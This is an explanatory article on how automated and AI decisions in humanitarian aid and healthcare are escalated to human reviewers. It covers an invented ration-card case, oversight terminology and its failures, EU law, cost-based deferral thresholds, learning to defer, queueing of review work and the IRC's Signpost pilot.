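# Escalation to human reviewers for AI decisions in humanitarian aid and healthcare: design, audits and failures

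## What an escalation path is and where the human stands

Aid agencies, hospitals, insurers and welfare offices use automated systems to check eligibility, rank needs, answer questions and raise clinical alerts. Some of these systems use machine learning, and many others apply fixed rules that officials wrote in advance. An organisation that handles hundreds of thousands of cases rarely has the staff to look at each one, so it lets the system deal with most of them and passes some to a person. An escalation path is the route a case takes from the system to a person who can change the outcome, and back to whoever the decision affects.

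### A suspended ration card

In an invented case, a family of six buys subsidised grain with a ration card. On the first of every month, a program searches the ration list for any identity number that appears on two cards and suspends both. The program follows a fixed rule and uses no machine learning. Last month, a clerk in another district mistyped a digit while registering a stranger, so the mother's number is now on the stranger's card too. On the third of the month, the card reader in the shop rejects the family's card.

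The match is the *trigger*, the condition that sends a case to a person. The case joins a *queue* of suspected duplicates. Eleven days later a *reviewer* in the district office opens it, sees two different birth dates and concludes that these are two different women. But only the state office has the *authority* to restore a card, so the case joins another queue there. The scheme's rules set a *deadline* of fifteen days, which passes. The *default*, meaning what the family gets while the case waits or if nobody answers, is that the card stays suspended. In the fifth week the state office restores it. Nobody corrects the mistyped digit, because the path has no *feedback* from reviewers to the people who keep the register. On the first of the following month the program suspends the family again.

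Every official in this story did what the rules asked, and the family still went five weeks without cheap grain.

Software engineers describe most of the same parts. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, an escalation pathway specifies triggers, named parties and response times. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, adds a confidence threshold below which an output goes to a reviewer, and a loop that returns the reviewer's findings to the test data. It also holds doubtful outputs until someone has reviewed them. That is a safe default for a draft contract, but a family whose ration card is on hold goes without rations while it waits. If the card had kept working until a reviewer confirmed the duplicate, the family would have lost nothing, even with the same error and the same slow office. The scheme would have risked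 some grain on the duplicates that turned out to be real. Some services let the system approve cases alone but leave refusals to a person, as with US rules that a clinician must sign off an insurer's denial.

### In, on and above the loop

Three terms describe a person's role in AI decisions. Human-in-the-loop means a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means the system acts while a person watches and can step in. Human-above-the-loop, which many writers call human-over-the-loop, means people set the rules, receive escalated cases and review results in aggregate, but do not see most decisions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, link each to a typical failure.

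| Position | In the ration scheme | How it fails, according to Darapaneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An officer approves every suspension before the card stops working | Slow, and turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises |
| On the loop | An officer watches suspensions appear on a screen and can halt one | Depends on vigilance, which decays |
| Above the loop | Officials set the matching rule, take disputed cards and read monthly totals | Notices harm to individuals late |

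They recommend layering the three by stakes, reserving approval of each decision for cases that involve large sums or vulnerable people. They say layered designs fail when escalation paths are unclear.

Sources use the terms for human oversight inconsistently, though. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reports that European Union guidance from 2019 uses "human in command" for someone who keeps ultimate authority even over an autonomous system. The same paper reserves "on the loop" for low-risk systems, while *LAAF* uses it for a supervisor of aggregate behaviour, a role closer to standing above the loop. *AI Assurance* calls an arrangement "human-in-the-loop" even though nobody looks at the outputs that clear the threshold. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces that phrase to at least three fields: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where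 the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's corrections become training data. A supplier who promises a human in the loop may therefore mean only that somebody labels examples.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop metaphor does damage. The original loop was a control circuit for remote machinery, in which sensors sent readings to an operator and the operator sent commands back. They argue that decision systems have no such return path. In everyday use, keeping someone "in the loop" means only informing them, without expecting them to act. An officer who receives a monthly list of suspended cards is in the loop in this sense, but may be unable to restore any of them.

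### Why volume pushes people upwards

Suppose the ration scheme covers two million cards and a proper review takes fifteen minutes. One reviewer gets through about 30 cases a day, or 600 a month. Checking every card every month would take more than 3,300 reviewers. If the program flags one card in a hundred, there are 20,000 cases a month and the scheme needs 34 reviewers, which a government might hire. If it hires only five, they clear 3,000 cases a month, the queue grows by 17,000, and most cases miss the fifteen-day deadline.

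A person who reviews a high volume of AI decisions has little time for each. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose employee reviews about 300 proposals a day from an AI agent, which leaves 96 seconds per proposal in an eight-hour day.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, treats this as a contradiction rather than a staffing problem. Agencies buy automation to save the time and expertise that meaningful oversight needs, so they save only to the extent that they relax oversight. The paper makes an exception for narrow tools, where the person need only judge whether an output makes sense in a wider context, but argues that this exception disappears with general-purpose AI, which takes over the analysis itself. *AI Assurance* offers a possible answer, which is that people should not re-check everything and the design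 should define which outputs need human judgement. This resolves the contradiction only if the decisions the trigger selects for review include the wrong ones.

Even a good trigger can escalate more cases than reviewers can handle. *From model failure to system harm*, on safety in healthcare AI, gives the example of a threshold that detects more cases of a disease but refers more patients to specialists than they can see, so waiting times lengthen and care gets worse. The paper recommends that organisations model this load before launch and agree in advance whether they will move the threshold, add staff, narrow the system's use or withdraw it if the load exceeds capacity.

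### Who starts the escalation

In the ration case the program started the escalation, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists, among the flawed assumptions behind human oversight, the belief that automated systems generally hand over cases they cannot handle. The paper comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may not pass the case on unless someone builds a mechanism for doing so. A welfare system, for instance, should alert an officer when income records conflict with declared income. The paper's cautionary example is the Babylon Health symptom checker in Britain's National Health Service, which failed to detect some serious conditions such as heart attacks. A system will not escalate a case because of a danger sign it misses or false data it has no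 reason to doubt. In the ration case, the mother's number really was on two cards, and no confidence score would have shown that one entry was a typing error.

Staff can start an escalation too. The shopkeeper has known the family for years and could quickly vouch for them if there were someone to call. A nurse may notice that a patient the software ranks as low priority looks grey. This route depends on how the organisation treats people who use it. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* (2026), a short guide for aid workers, warns that people will not override a recommendation if doing so feels risky, bureaucratic or discouraged. It recommends recording every override and matching the reviewer to the decision, since a water engineer and a protection specialist will notice different errors.

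The affected person can also appeal (ask for a different decision) or complain (report that something went wrong). An appeal can reveal errors that neither the software nor the staff would notice. The mother, for example, knows that she has never lived in the other district, but none of the databases involved contains that fact. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should be able to question an AI-supported recommendation, ask for clarification and obtain human review or a further clinical assessment. The aid workers' guide likewise calls for channels through which people in crisis can flag errors and contest decisions. But appeals place the greatest burden on people with the fewest resources, who have to learn that a decision exists, work out that it is wrong and find the office that can change it.

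### What is different about aid and care

A shopper whom a fraud filter rejects can try another shop, but a refugee usually has only one food distribution and a rural patient only one clinic. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a patient's right to refuse AI in their care means something only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. The same holds for a right to wait for a human reviewer. If a five-week wait means missed meals or a later diagnosis, a correct decision at the end fixes the record but doesn't undo the harm.

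Reviewers are scarce as well. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) quotes a Lancet article by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who note that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries have extraordinarily large patient loads. They call oversight that assumes continuous human availability "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" in these settings. Poor connectivity makes the problem worse. A clinic without a signal cannot send an alert to a specialist, and when a reviewer restores someone's card, that person cannot buy food with it until the shop's card reader has downloaded the decision.

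Darapaneni and colleagues observe that a person in India may be reading the explanation of a decision in a second language on a basic phone, and that even an accurate explanation is of little use if the person cannot contest the decision with it. They also note that algorithmic harm tends to be small for each person but large in total, and that individual grievance procedures handle this kind of harm worst. People who depend on an agency for food may also hesitate to accuse it of a mistake, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system works.

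Aid workers are already using AI without waiting for an escalation path. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy reports that in 2026, 75% of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI tools for work, but fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal AI policy.

### What makes review real

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, writing out of a collaboration between Duke Health in North Carolina and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, argue that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises the four conditions that they set:

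- knowledge of the system;
- time to assess its outputs;
- authority to challenge its recommendations;
- practical ability to intervene.

*From model failure to system harm* lists the same four under more technical names (epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness). The district officer in the ration case knew enough to get the answer right and had enough time once the file was open, but had no authority. A reviewer can also have authority without the practical ability to use it. The state office had the power to restore the card, but nobody there got to the file for more than two weeks.

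The EDPS uses a different list, by Sterz and colleagues. The system must provide a means to override it, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, the agency to act on it and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. This list does not include time as a separate item, though the EDPS asks for it elsewhere, and the Duke and Erasmus list leaves out intentions. Two of the EDPS's cases suggest why both omissions matter.

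Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a points-based formula, not machine learning, to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. This arrangement would have failed any version of the four conditions. Australia's Robodebt scheme is harder to judge by those conditions. From 2016 to 2019, this fixed-rule system compared tax records with welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power to stop a wrong notice and understood enough to do so, but management rewarded the number of notices and many employees processed them without proper review. Reviewers can therefore have the knowledge, authority and technical means to override a decision and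 still have strong incentives not to.

Human review is nominal (other writers say "ceremonial" or "symbolic") when it exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the knowledge, time, authority or practical ability to change outcomes. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the signer could have decided otherwise. The review also found no study among its included reports that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that a nominal checkpoint can satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

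Nominal review may be worse than none. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly when they expect people to catch its mistakes. Nominal review can also shift blame to the reviewer. The US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). A clinician who approves an output becomes the obvious person to hold responsible for it. Wilson and colleagues call talk of human involvement "humanwashing" when its main purpose is to make a system look good. They quote the public policy scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then "shirk accountability" for the harm.

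The critics disagree about the remedy. The Duke and Erasmus researchers want organisations to build the four conditions into procurement, deployment, monitoring and retirement of a system. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who describe human-in-the-loop oversight as "symbolic reassurance", doubt that a better-equipped reviewer is enough. They cite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, and also argue that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who face several overlapping disadvantages. They would give communities the power to suspend a harmful system and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and deploy it.

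### Oversight in layers

The ration case gives that doubt some support. A reviewer who met all four conditions would have restored one card in ten minutes, but the matching rule would still have suspended the next family. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight watches many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

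Each layer runs the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The worked example is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices a wrong output, judges it a danger to the patient, overrides it and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer sees similar errors accumulating on a dashboard. A governance committee then limits the software to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead suspends it and reports to the vendor. A person who finds a risk they cannot fix can flag it to the layer that can. In the ration scheme, the missing flag would come from the district officer, who would tell whoever maintains the matching rule that it cannot distinguish fraud from a typing error.

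In this framework, monitoring can fail in three ways: the information is unavailable, the overseer doesn't notice it, or the overseer misreads it. Intervention requires a capable person and a feasible action. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which is a harder test than whether a review took place. They tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two designated overseers might each have relied on the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps in planned oversight, but it doesn't test whether the resulting oversight reduces harm.

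Darapaneni and colleagues assess the whole arrangement with a test that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven devised for autonomous weapons. Under "tracking", the system must respond to human reasons. Under "tracing", someone must be able to follow its behaviour back to a person who understood it and could influence it. They judge that India's ration shops, where the national biometric identity system, Aadhaar, could block a sale, failed both conditions because the system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for a refusal.

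### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) places a matching duty on organisations that use these systems. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, takes this to mean that a hospital must designate qualified staff for each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. Article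 14 does not set a response time or specify what happens by default to a person waiting for a review.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original start date of 2 August, according to the National Law Review. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated on 21 October 2026, now gives two dates:

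- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a group that includes migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes;
- 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the exception rests on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Wilson and colleagues object that the word "solely" allows an organisation to avoid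 the rule by adding a person to the process. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed that loophole. In its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, it treated the score itself as the automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. The EDPS suggests a similar rule of thumb, that an organisation should presume a process is automated where staff lean heavily on a system's recommendations.

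The two laws also differ in scope. Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, but the AI Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The duplicate check in the ration case would therefore fall outside the Act. Neither law would normally apply to a government that runs its own ration list outside the Union. In India, Darapaneni and colleagues find no statutory right to an explanation of an automated decision. A family there would have to rely on general remedies, such as a constitutional petition to a High Court.

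## Models of which cases to send to a person

A service that cannot have a person review every AI decision has to choose which ones to send. Engineers and statisticians have studied this choice since at least 1970, mostly for image recognition, fraud checks and content moderation. Most of their models compare the likely benefit of a review with the resources it takes.

### The escalation threshold

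For a decision the system has just made, let *p* be the probability of an error, *H* the harm if nobody corrects it, *r* the probability that a review would correct it, and *c* the cost of the review and the delay.

Without a review, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. With one, the service pays *c* and the reviewer still misses some errors, so the total is *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. Review is the better option when

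*p* × *H* × *r* > *c*

or, rearranged, when *p* exceeds *c* / (*r* × *H*). That ratio is the escalation threshold.

Suppose that a wrongful suspension in the ration scheme costs a family grain worth $40, a review costs $2, and reviewers correct 70% of the wrong suspensions they look at. A suspension should then go to a person if its chance of being wrong is above 2 / (0.7 × 40), or about 7%. If the harm were $4,000, as it might be for a missed infection, the threshold would drop to 0.07%. If reviewers corrected only 10% of errors, the threshold for ration suspensions would rise to 50%. Fewer cases are worth sending when reviewers correct fewer errors, and none are worth sending when review is purely nominal (*r* = 0).

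In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derive a formula of the same shape for how long a reviewer should spend on each AI draft. They assume that checking reduces the remaining risk of error quickly at first, then more slowly. Checking is worth starting only if the risk exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss from a missed error. Above that threshold, each doubling of the risk justifies the same number of extra minutes. A fixed five minutes per case is therefore too long for cases just above the threshold and too short for the riskiest ones.

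Delay affects the calculation in two ways. If the system holds a decision until someone reviews it, people who were assessed correctly also wait, and a correct approval that sits in a queue for a week means a week without food aid. If the decision takes effect immediately, a slow review prevents less harm, because some has already happened by the time the decision is corrected.

The result also depends on whose losses the organisation counts. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) expresses all losses as expected monetary losses, including liability and penalties from errors and lost customers from delays. An aid agency that used this method would assign a low cost to a five-week wait, because the families have no other supplier to switch to.

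### Chow's rule

The best-known precursor of this threshold is in C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which covers pattern recognition systems that can abstain from answering. In this literature, "rejecting" a case means abstaining on it, not refusing an applicant.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question. Let an error carry a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of *c*. The system answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, "no" if it is below *c*, and otherwise abstains. With *c* = 0.2, it answers only if that probability is above 80% or below 20%. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that *c* has to be less than 0.5, because otherwise a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, would be at least as good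 as abstaining.

Chow's rule is the escalation threshold with *H* and *r* both set to 1. It assumes that every error does equal harm and that every abstention carries the same penalty, whoever takes the case next. The full threshold can be lower for a wrongful refusal of food than for a duplicate payment, and it accounts for errors that reviewers miss.

### Learning to defer

A reviewer is rarely equally good at every kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed *learning to defer* in *Predict Responsibly*. The software trains on both the correct answers and a person's past decisions, then sends that person the cases they are likely to decide better than it would. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

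The paper's example is software that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the software's uncertain answer. Similarly, if a reviewer treats one group unfairly, sending the reviewer more of that group's cases makes the outcome worse. The paper's experiments used partly synthetic decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain.

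Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when all errors count equally and review carries no penalty, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the software to be right. They show that training the software first, then comparing estimates of its reliability and the expert's on each case, can fail. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the software is too simple to fit both. It compromises when trained alone and does badly on each group, but training it with the expert's record lets it leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one. Their method trains the software this way by adding "defer" to the answers it can give.

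*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Standard learning to defer did no better than the AI alone, also reaching 92.0%. A version that could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases.

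Two details limit what an aid agency or clinic could take from this. Each radiologist had read only some of the images, so the researchers pooled all the readings into one composite expert, which removes the differences between individuals that a real rota would have. Also, a router given only the disease in question did as well as the best router that also used the AI's output or the image. The gain seems to have come from knowing who is good at which disease, much of which a hospital could put in a table. On two larger datasets, standard learning to defer did beat the AI and the radiologists, but the researchers simulated the AI and the AI-assisted readings for those datasets.

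Reviewers' accuracy also changes over a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as depending on how many cases the person has already handled, and sets lower and upper limits on their workload.

### Checking part of a case

All of these methods send the whole case to a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Should Humans Step In?* which parts of a case a person should check. In their method, an AI scores every factor in a file, a "dispatching rule" chooses a few factors for a person to judge, and a statistical model combines the scores and judgments to predict the final decision.

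For each factor, the rule in its simplest form multiplies the variation in human judgements that the AI's scores do not predict by how strongly that variation bears on the outcome. An AI that is always one point too generous needs little checking on this measure, because the statistical model can subtract the point. An AI that gives nearly everyone the same score needs much more, because its scores predict little of the variation in human judgements.

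Tan and her co-authors tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They split peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and used three inexpensive language models. When one of these, GPT-5-mini, gave papers an overall score from 1 to 10, its average error was 1.87 points, measured against the reviewers' average score. It also recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. A statistical model that used only GPT-5-mini's scores on the ten aspects cut the average error to about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced it to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for human judgements on all ten. With the other two language models, the error with human judgements on three aspects was within 0.013 points of the error with human judgements on all ten.

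The dispatching rule picked the same three aspects for every paper (the rigour of the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed list would have done equally well. A more intuitive rule, asking people about the aspects where they were most likely to disagree with the AI, did clearly worse. The dispatching rule never selected ethics, because at most 3.8% of reviews mentioned it and a rule based on variation misses aspects that are important but rare. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations decide in advance that some factors always need a person, which in their data added one question per paper.

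The researchers used a language model to extract the "human" judgements from existing reviews instead of asking reviewers questions. Those reviews came from the same people whose scores they were predicting. When they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects closed 89–95% of the gap between AI-only and full information, compared with 94–98% when the judgements and scores came from the same people. They call their results a likely optimistic proxy and do not claim that the approach saves hours, since a reviewer still has to read the paper. In the ration scheme, the equivalent would be for the officer to compare two birth dates before opening the rest of the file. The approach is still untested in medicine and other high-stakes uses.

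### Why a confidence score is a poor trigger

Rules that send whole cases need an estimate of *p*, and the easiest one to get is the system's own confidence score. A score is *calibrated* if, among decisions with a score of 90%, nine in ten are right. Chow's rule can tolerate some inaccuracy. With *c* = 0.2, the system answers whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But if the score is 90% and the true probability is 70%, the system answers a case it should have sent to a person.

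Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. Hendrickx and colleagues note that using a single threshold means assuming the score is equally reliable for all cases. A clinic's software might be well calibrated for adults but badly overconfident for infants. Separate thresholds help with this, but setting them requires enough data on each group, and data is scarcest for small groups.

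Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity from novelty. A case is ambiguous when similar cases have had different outcomes, and novel when it is unlike anything in the training data. Many common classifiers learn only the boundary between two answers, so a novel case can get a high confidence score because it falls far from that boundary. Detecting such cases requires a separate check of how similar each case is to the training data.

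Language models' confidence can also be misleading. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and Islam (2026) tested several models on 500 medical questions that they made harder, in one version by removing the correct option so that the right response was to abstain. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, but confidence did not fall with it, and some models kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of estimating confidence during medical consultations and finds that medical data worsen the known limits of scores based on word probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers. It proposes instead checking which symptoms support a diagnosis, which contradict it and which are missing.

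When conditions change, the same score can start to carry a higher risk of error, even if it was well calibrated before. Wang and Rachev model this as "reliability drift". Retraining can take hours to weeks, and the service has to keep running in the meantime.

The organisation may not notice, because it usually learns the truth only about cases that a person has reviewed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few early reviews can make one confidence level look safer than it is. The system then stops escalating cases at that level and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. The paper's algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so a new system escalates many cases at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. The paper's model assumes that the experts are always right, which makes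 each review more informative than it would be in practice.

### Fixed triggers and random samples

For these reasons, a service can add triggers that send a case to a person regardless of its score. In a clinic, these would include danger signs such as chest pain or a convulsion. A mistake in these cases does so much harm that the threshold for sending them to a person falls below anything a score can measure. At a threshold of 0.07%, the software would have to distinguish a case that is 99.9% safe from one that is 99.95% safe. Refusals are another common trigger, because a wrongful refusal harms the person least able to bear it. Cases involving children can also be a trigger, because the stakes are high and the training data may have come mostly from adults.

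Fixed triggers catch only the dangers their designers anticipated. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining cases can reveal others, including cases where the system was confident and wrong. Tan and colleagues recommend full human review of a random share of cases for this reason. Reviewers can also use the results to estimate how many errors the triggers miss.

Reviews done mainly to learn from a case compete with urgent ones for reviewers' time. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) address this by putting the cases meant for learning in a separate queue. Reviewers take these cases first, but the queue never holds more than one.

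### The catch rate

Flagging an error does not correct it. The catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that the whole path corrects in time, is a product of three shares:

catch rate = share of errors that the trigger flags × share of flagged errors that the reviewer spots × share of spotted errors that someone acts on in time

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 50 are wrong. The trigger flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones.

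| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose reviewers spot 70% of the 40 flagged errors. They find 28 and miss 12, and they never see the 10 that weren't flagged. For a real service, only experiments can supply the 70% figure. If someone acts on all 28 in time, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 1, or 56%. If a quarter of the corrections arrive after the food distribution has ended, the rate falls to 42%, or 21 errors caught a day.

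Perfect reviewers would catch only 40 of the 50 errors (80%), because the trigger doesn't send them the other 10. With a perfect trigger, the same reviewers would catch 35 (70%).

The figures that managers usually see can mislead them. Seven in ten flagged decisions are right, so reviewers mostly confirm the system's work. If reviewers never change a right decision, the override rate is 28 out of 135 flagged decisions, or 21%. A manager could take the other 79% as a sign that the system is sound, although 12 of those 107 confirmed decisions are wrong.

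### Reviewer capacity and waiting time

At five minutes a case, 135 cases take 11 hours and 15 minutes. If the service has 12 reviewer-hours a day, reviewers are busy about 94% of the time, and 144 cases would fill all 12 hours.

A staffing plan might treat 94% as efficient, but waiting times become long well before 100%. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result of queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

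average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × average review time

Here *u* is the share of time that reviewers are busy, and *v* measures how uneven review times are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and join a single queue. It treats the team as one reviewer, and it holds only while *u* is below 1. If nobody drops out of the queue and *v* is 1, a common assumption for uneven work, the example gives these waits in working hours:

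| Flagged cases per day | Reviewers busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 11 minutes |
| 120 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 135 | 94% | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 140 | 97% | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| 143 | 99% | 11 hours 55 minutes |
| 144 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 100 to 120 cases adds 14 minutes to the average wait, while going from 140 to 143 adds nine hours. These are long-run averages, so a service that runs at 99% of capacity for a single day will not reach the full delay. But cases in aid and care rarely arrive steadily, and a crowd on registration day makes the wait longer than the formula predicts.

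A small change can use up the remaining capacity. If the trigger flags 11% of right decisions instead of 10%, the total passes 144 cases a day. The team would also fall behind if reviews averaged five minutes and 20 seconds, or if it reviewed a random 1% of the unflagged cases. That sample would add about nine cases a day and include a wrong decision about once every ten days. At 150 cases a day, the backlog grows by six every day and reaches a full day's work after 24 working days.

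Uneven review times lengthen the wait even if the average review still takes five minutes. If nine cases in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32, the average wait at 135 cases a day rises from 75 minutes to 159. Errors that get past review can create this mix of short and long cases when they come back as complaints. In the example, 22 wrong decisions go uncorrected each day and the team has only 45 spare minutes, so it would be overloaded if it also had to handle two half-hour complaints. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI relieves an overloaded team only if review plus the expected time for later repairs takes less time than doing the work by hand.

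### Moving the threshold with the queue

A longer queue raises *c*, because each new case delays those behind it. Several models therefore adjust the threshold to the queue. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a post goes to human moderators when the loss that review could avoid outweighs the delay it would cause others. They criticise fixed thresholds for overloading reviewers on some days and underusing them on others. Saketos and colleagues apply a similar rule to a language model that answers medical exam questions. In their simulations, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could finish each question before the next arrived, but made a large difference when they could not.

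A moving threshold can reduce scrutiny when more is needed. In one calculation by Bartolucci and Vivo, the queue grows as risky drafts become more common, and the risk at which a reviewer checks a draft rises from about 11% to 33%. Wang and Rachev find that a backlog raises the threshold, while a known fall in the system's reliability lowers it. Past a certain combination of arrivals and drift, no threshold both meets the safety standard and keeps the queue finite.

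None of these models includes unequal treatment in the total cost it minimises. Under a moving threshold, a family whose card the program suspends on a busy Monday may get no review, while a family in the same situation gets one on Thursday. A service could limit this by exempting its fixed triggers from the adjustment, if it has enough staff to review those cases on its busiest day.

For some decisions, even a short wait is too long. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. If the wait is longer, the organisation has to add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, block that type of action or treat it as denied. *SARC* requires denial as the declared default when nobody can respond in time. The effect on the person concerned depends on the action. Denying a proposal to suspend a ration card keeps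 the card working, but denying a proposal to issue one leaves the family without it.

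## Escalation designs that aid and health organisations describe

An organisation that is just starting to use AI lacks the numbers needed for the models in the previous section, so it has to use judgement to decide which cases a person should review. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), which helps people displaced by conflict and disaster, has described how it did this for Signpost, its digital information service.

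People write to Signpost to ask where they can sleep tonight, how to claim asylum or whether they may work. Until recently, a trained moderator answered each message. Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, reports that Signpost has reached 20 million people. Nearly 591,000 of them, about 3%, received one-to-one guidance, and the rest used its published information. Jeannie Annan, who runs research and innovation at the IRC, presents AI as a way to reach more people while aid budgets shrink.

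### Signpost's pilot, where staff checked every answer

In a six-month pilot, the IRC ran an AI assistant in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. The assistant drafted replies, and a human in the loop checked each one. The only trigger for bypassing the AI was sensitivity, so the most sensitive questions went straight to staff. By default, the client got no reply until a member of staff had dealt with the question.

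Moderators and protection officers (staff who specialise in risks such as violence and exploitation) scored the drafts. According to Annan, the pass rate rose from 52% to 77% over the pilot, and staff reported working about 70% faster. The IRC itself reports that roughly 75% of drafts met quality standards and that productivity rose by nearly 70%. It concluded that the drafts needed human review before anyone could safely share them.

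A pass did not mean that an answer was factually right. Signpost's quality framework has four standards:

- **Trauma-informed:** the reply matches the client's tone and includes suitable words of support.
- **Client-centred:** it is clear, specific to the client and deals with their most urgent concern.
- **Safe:** it keeps confidences, avoids opinions and stereotypes, and redirects the client to an expert when the case meets the escalation criteria.
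- **Honest about its limits:** it promises nothing that Signpost or another organisation may fail to deliver, and doesn't order the client about.

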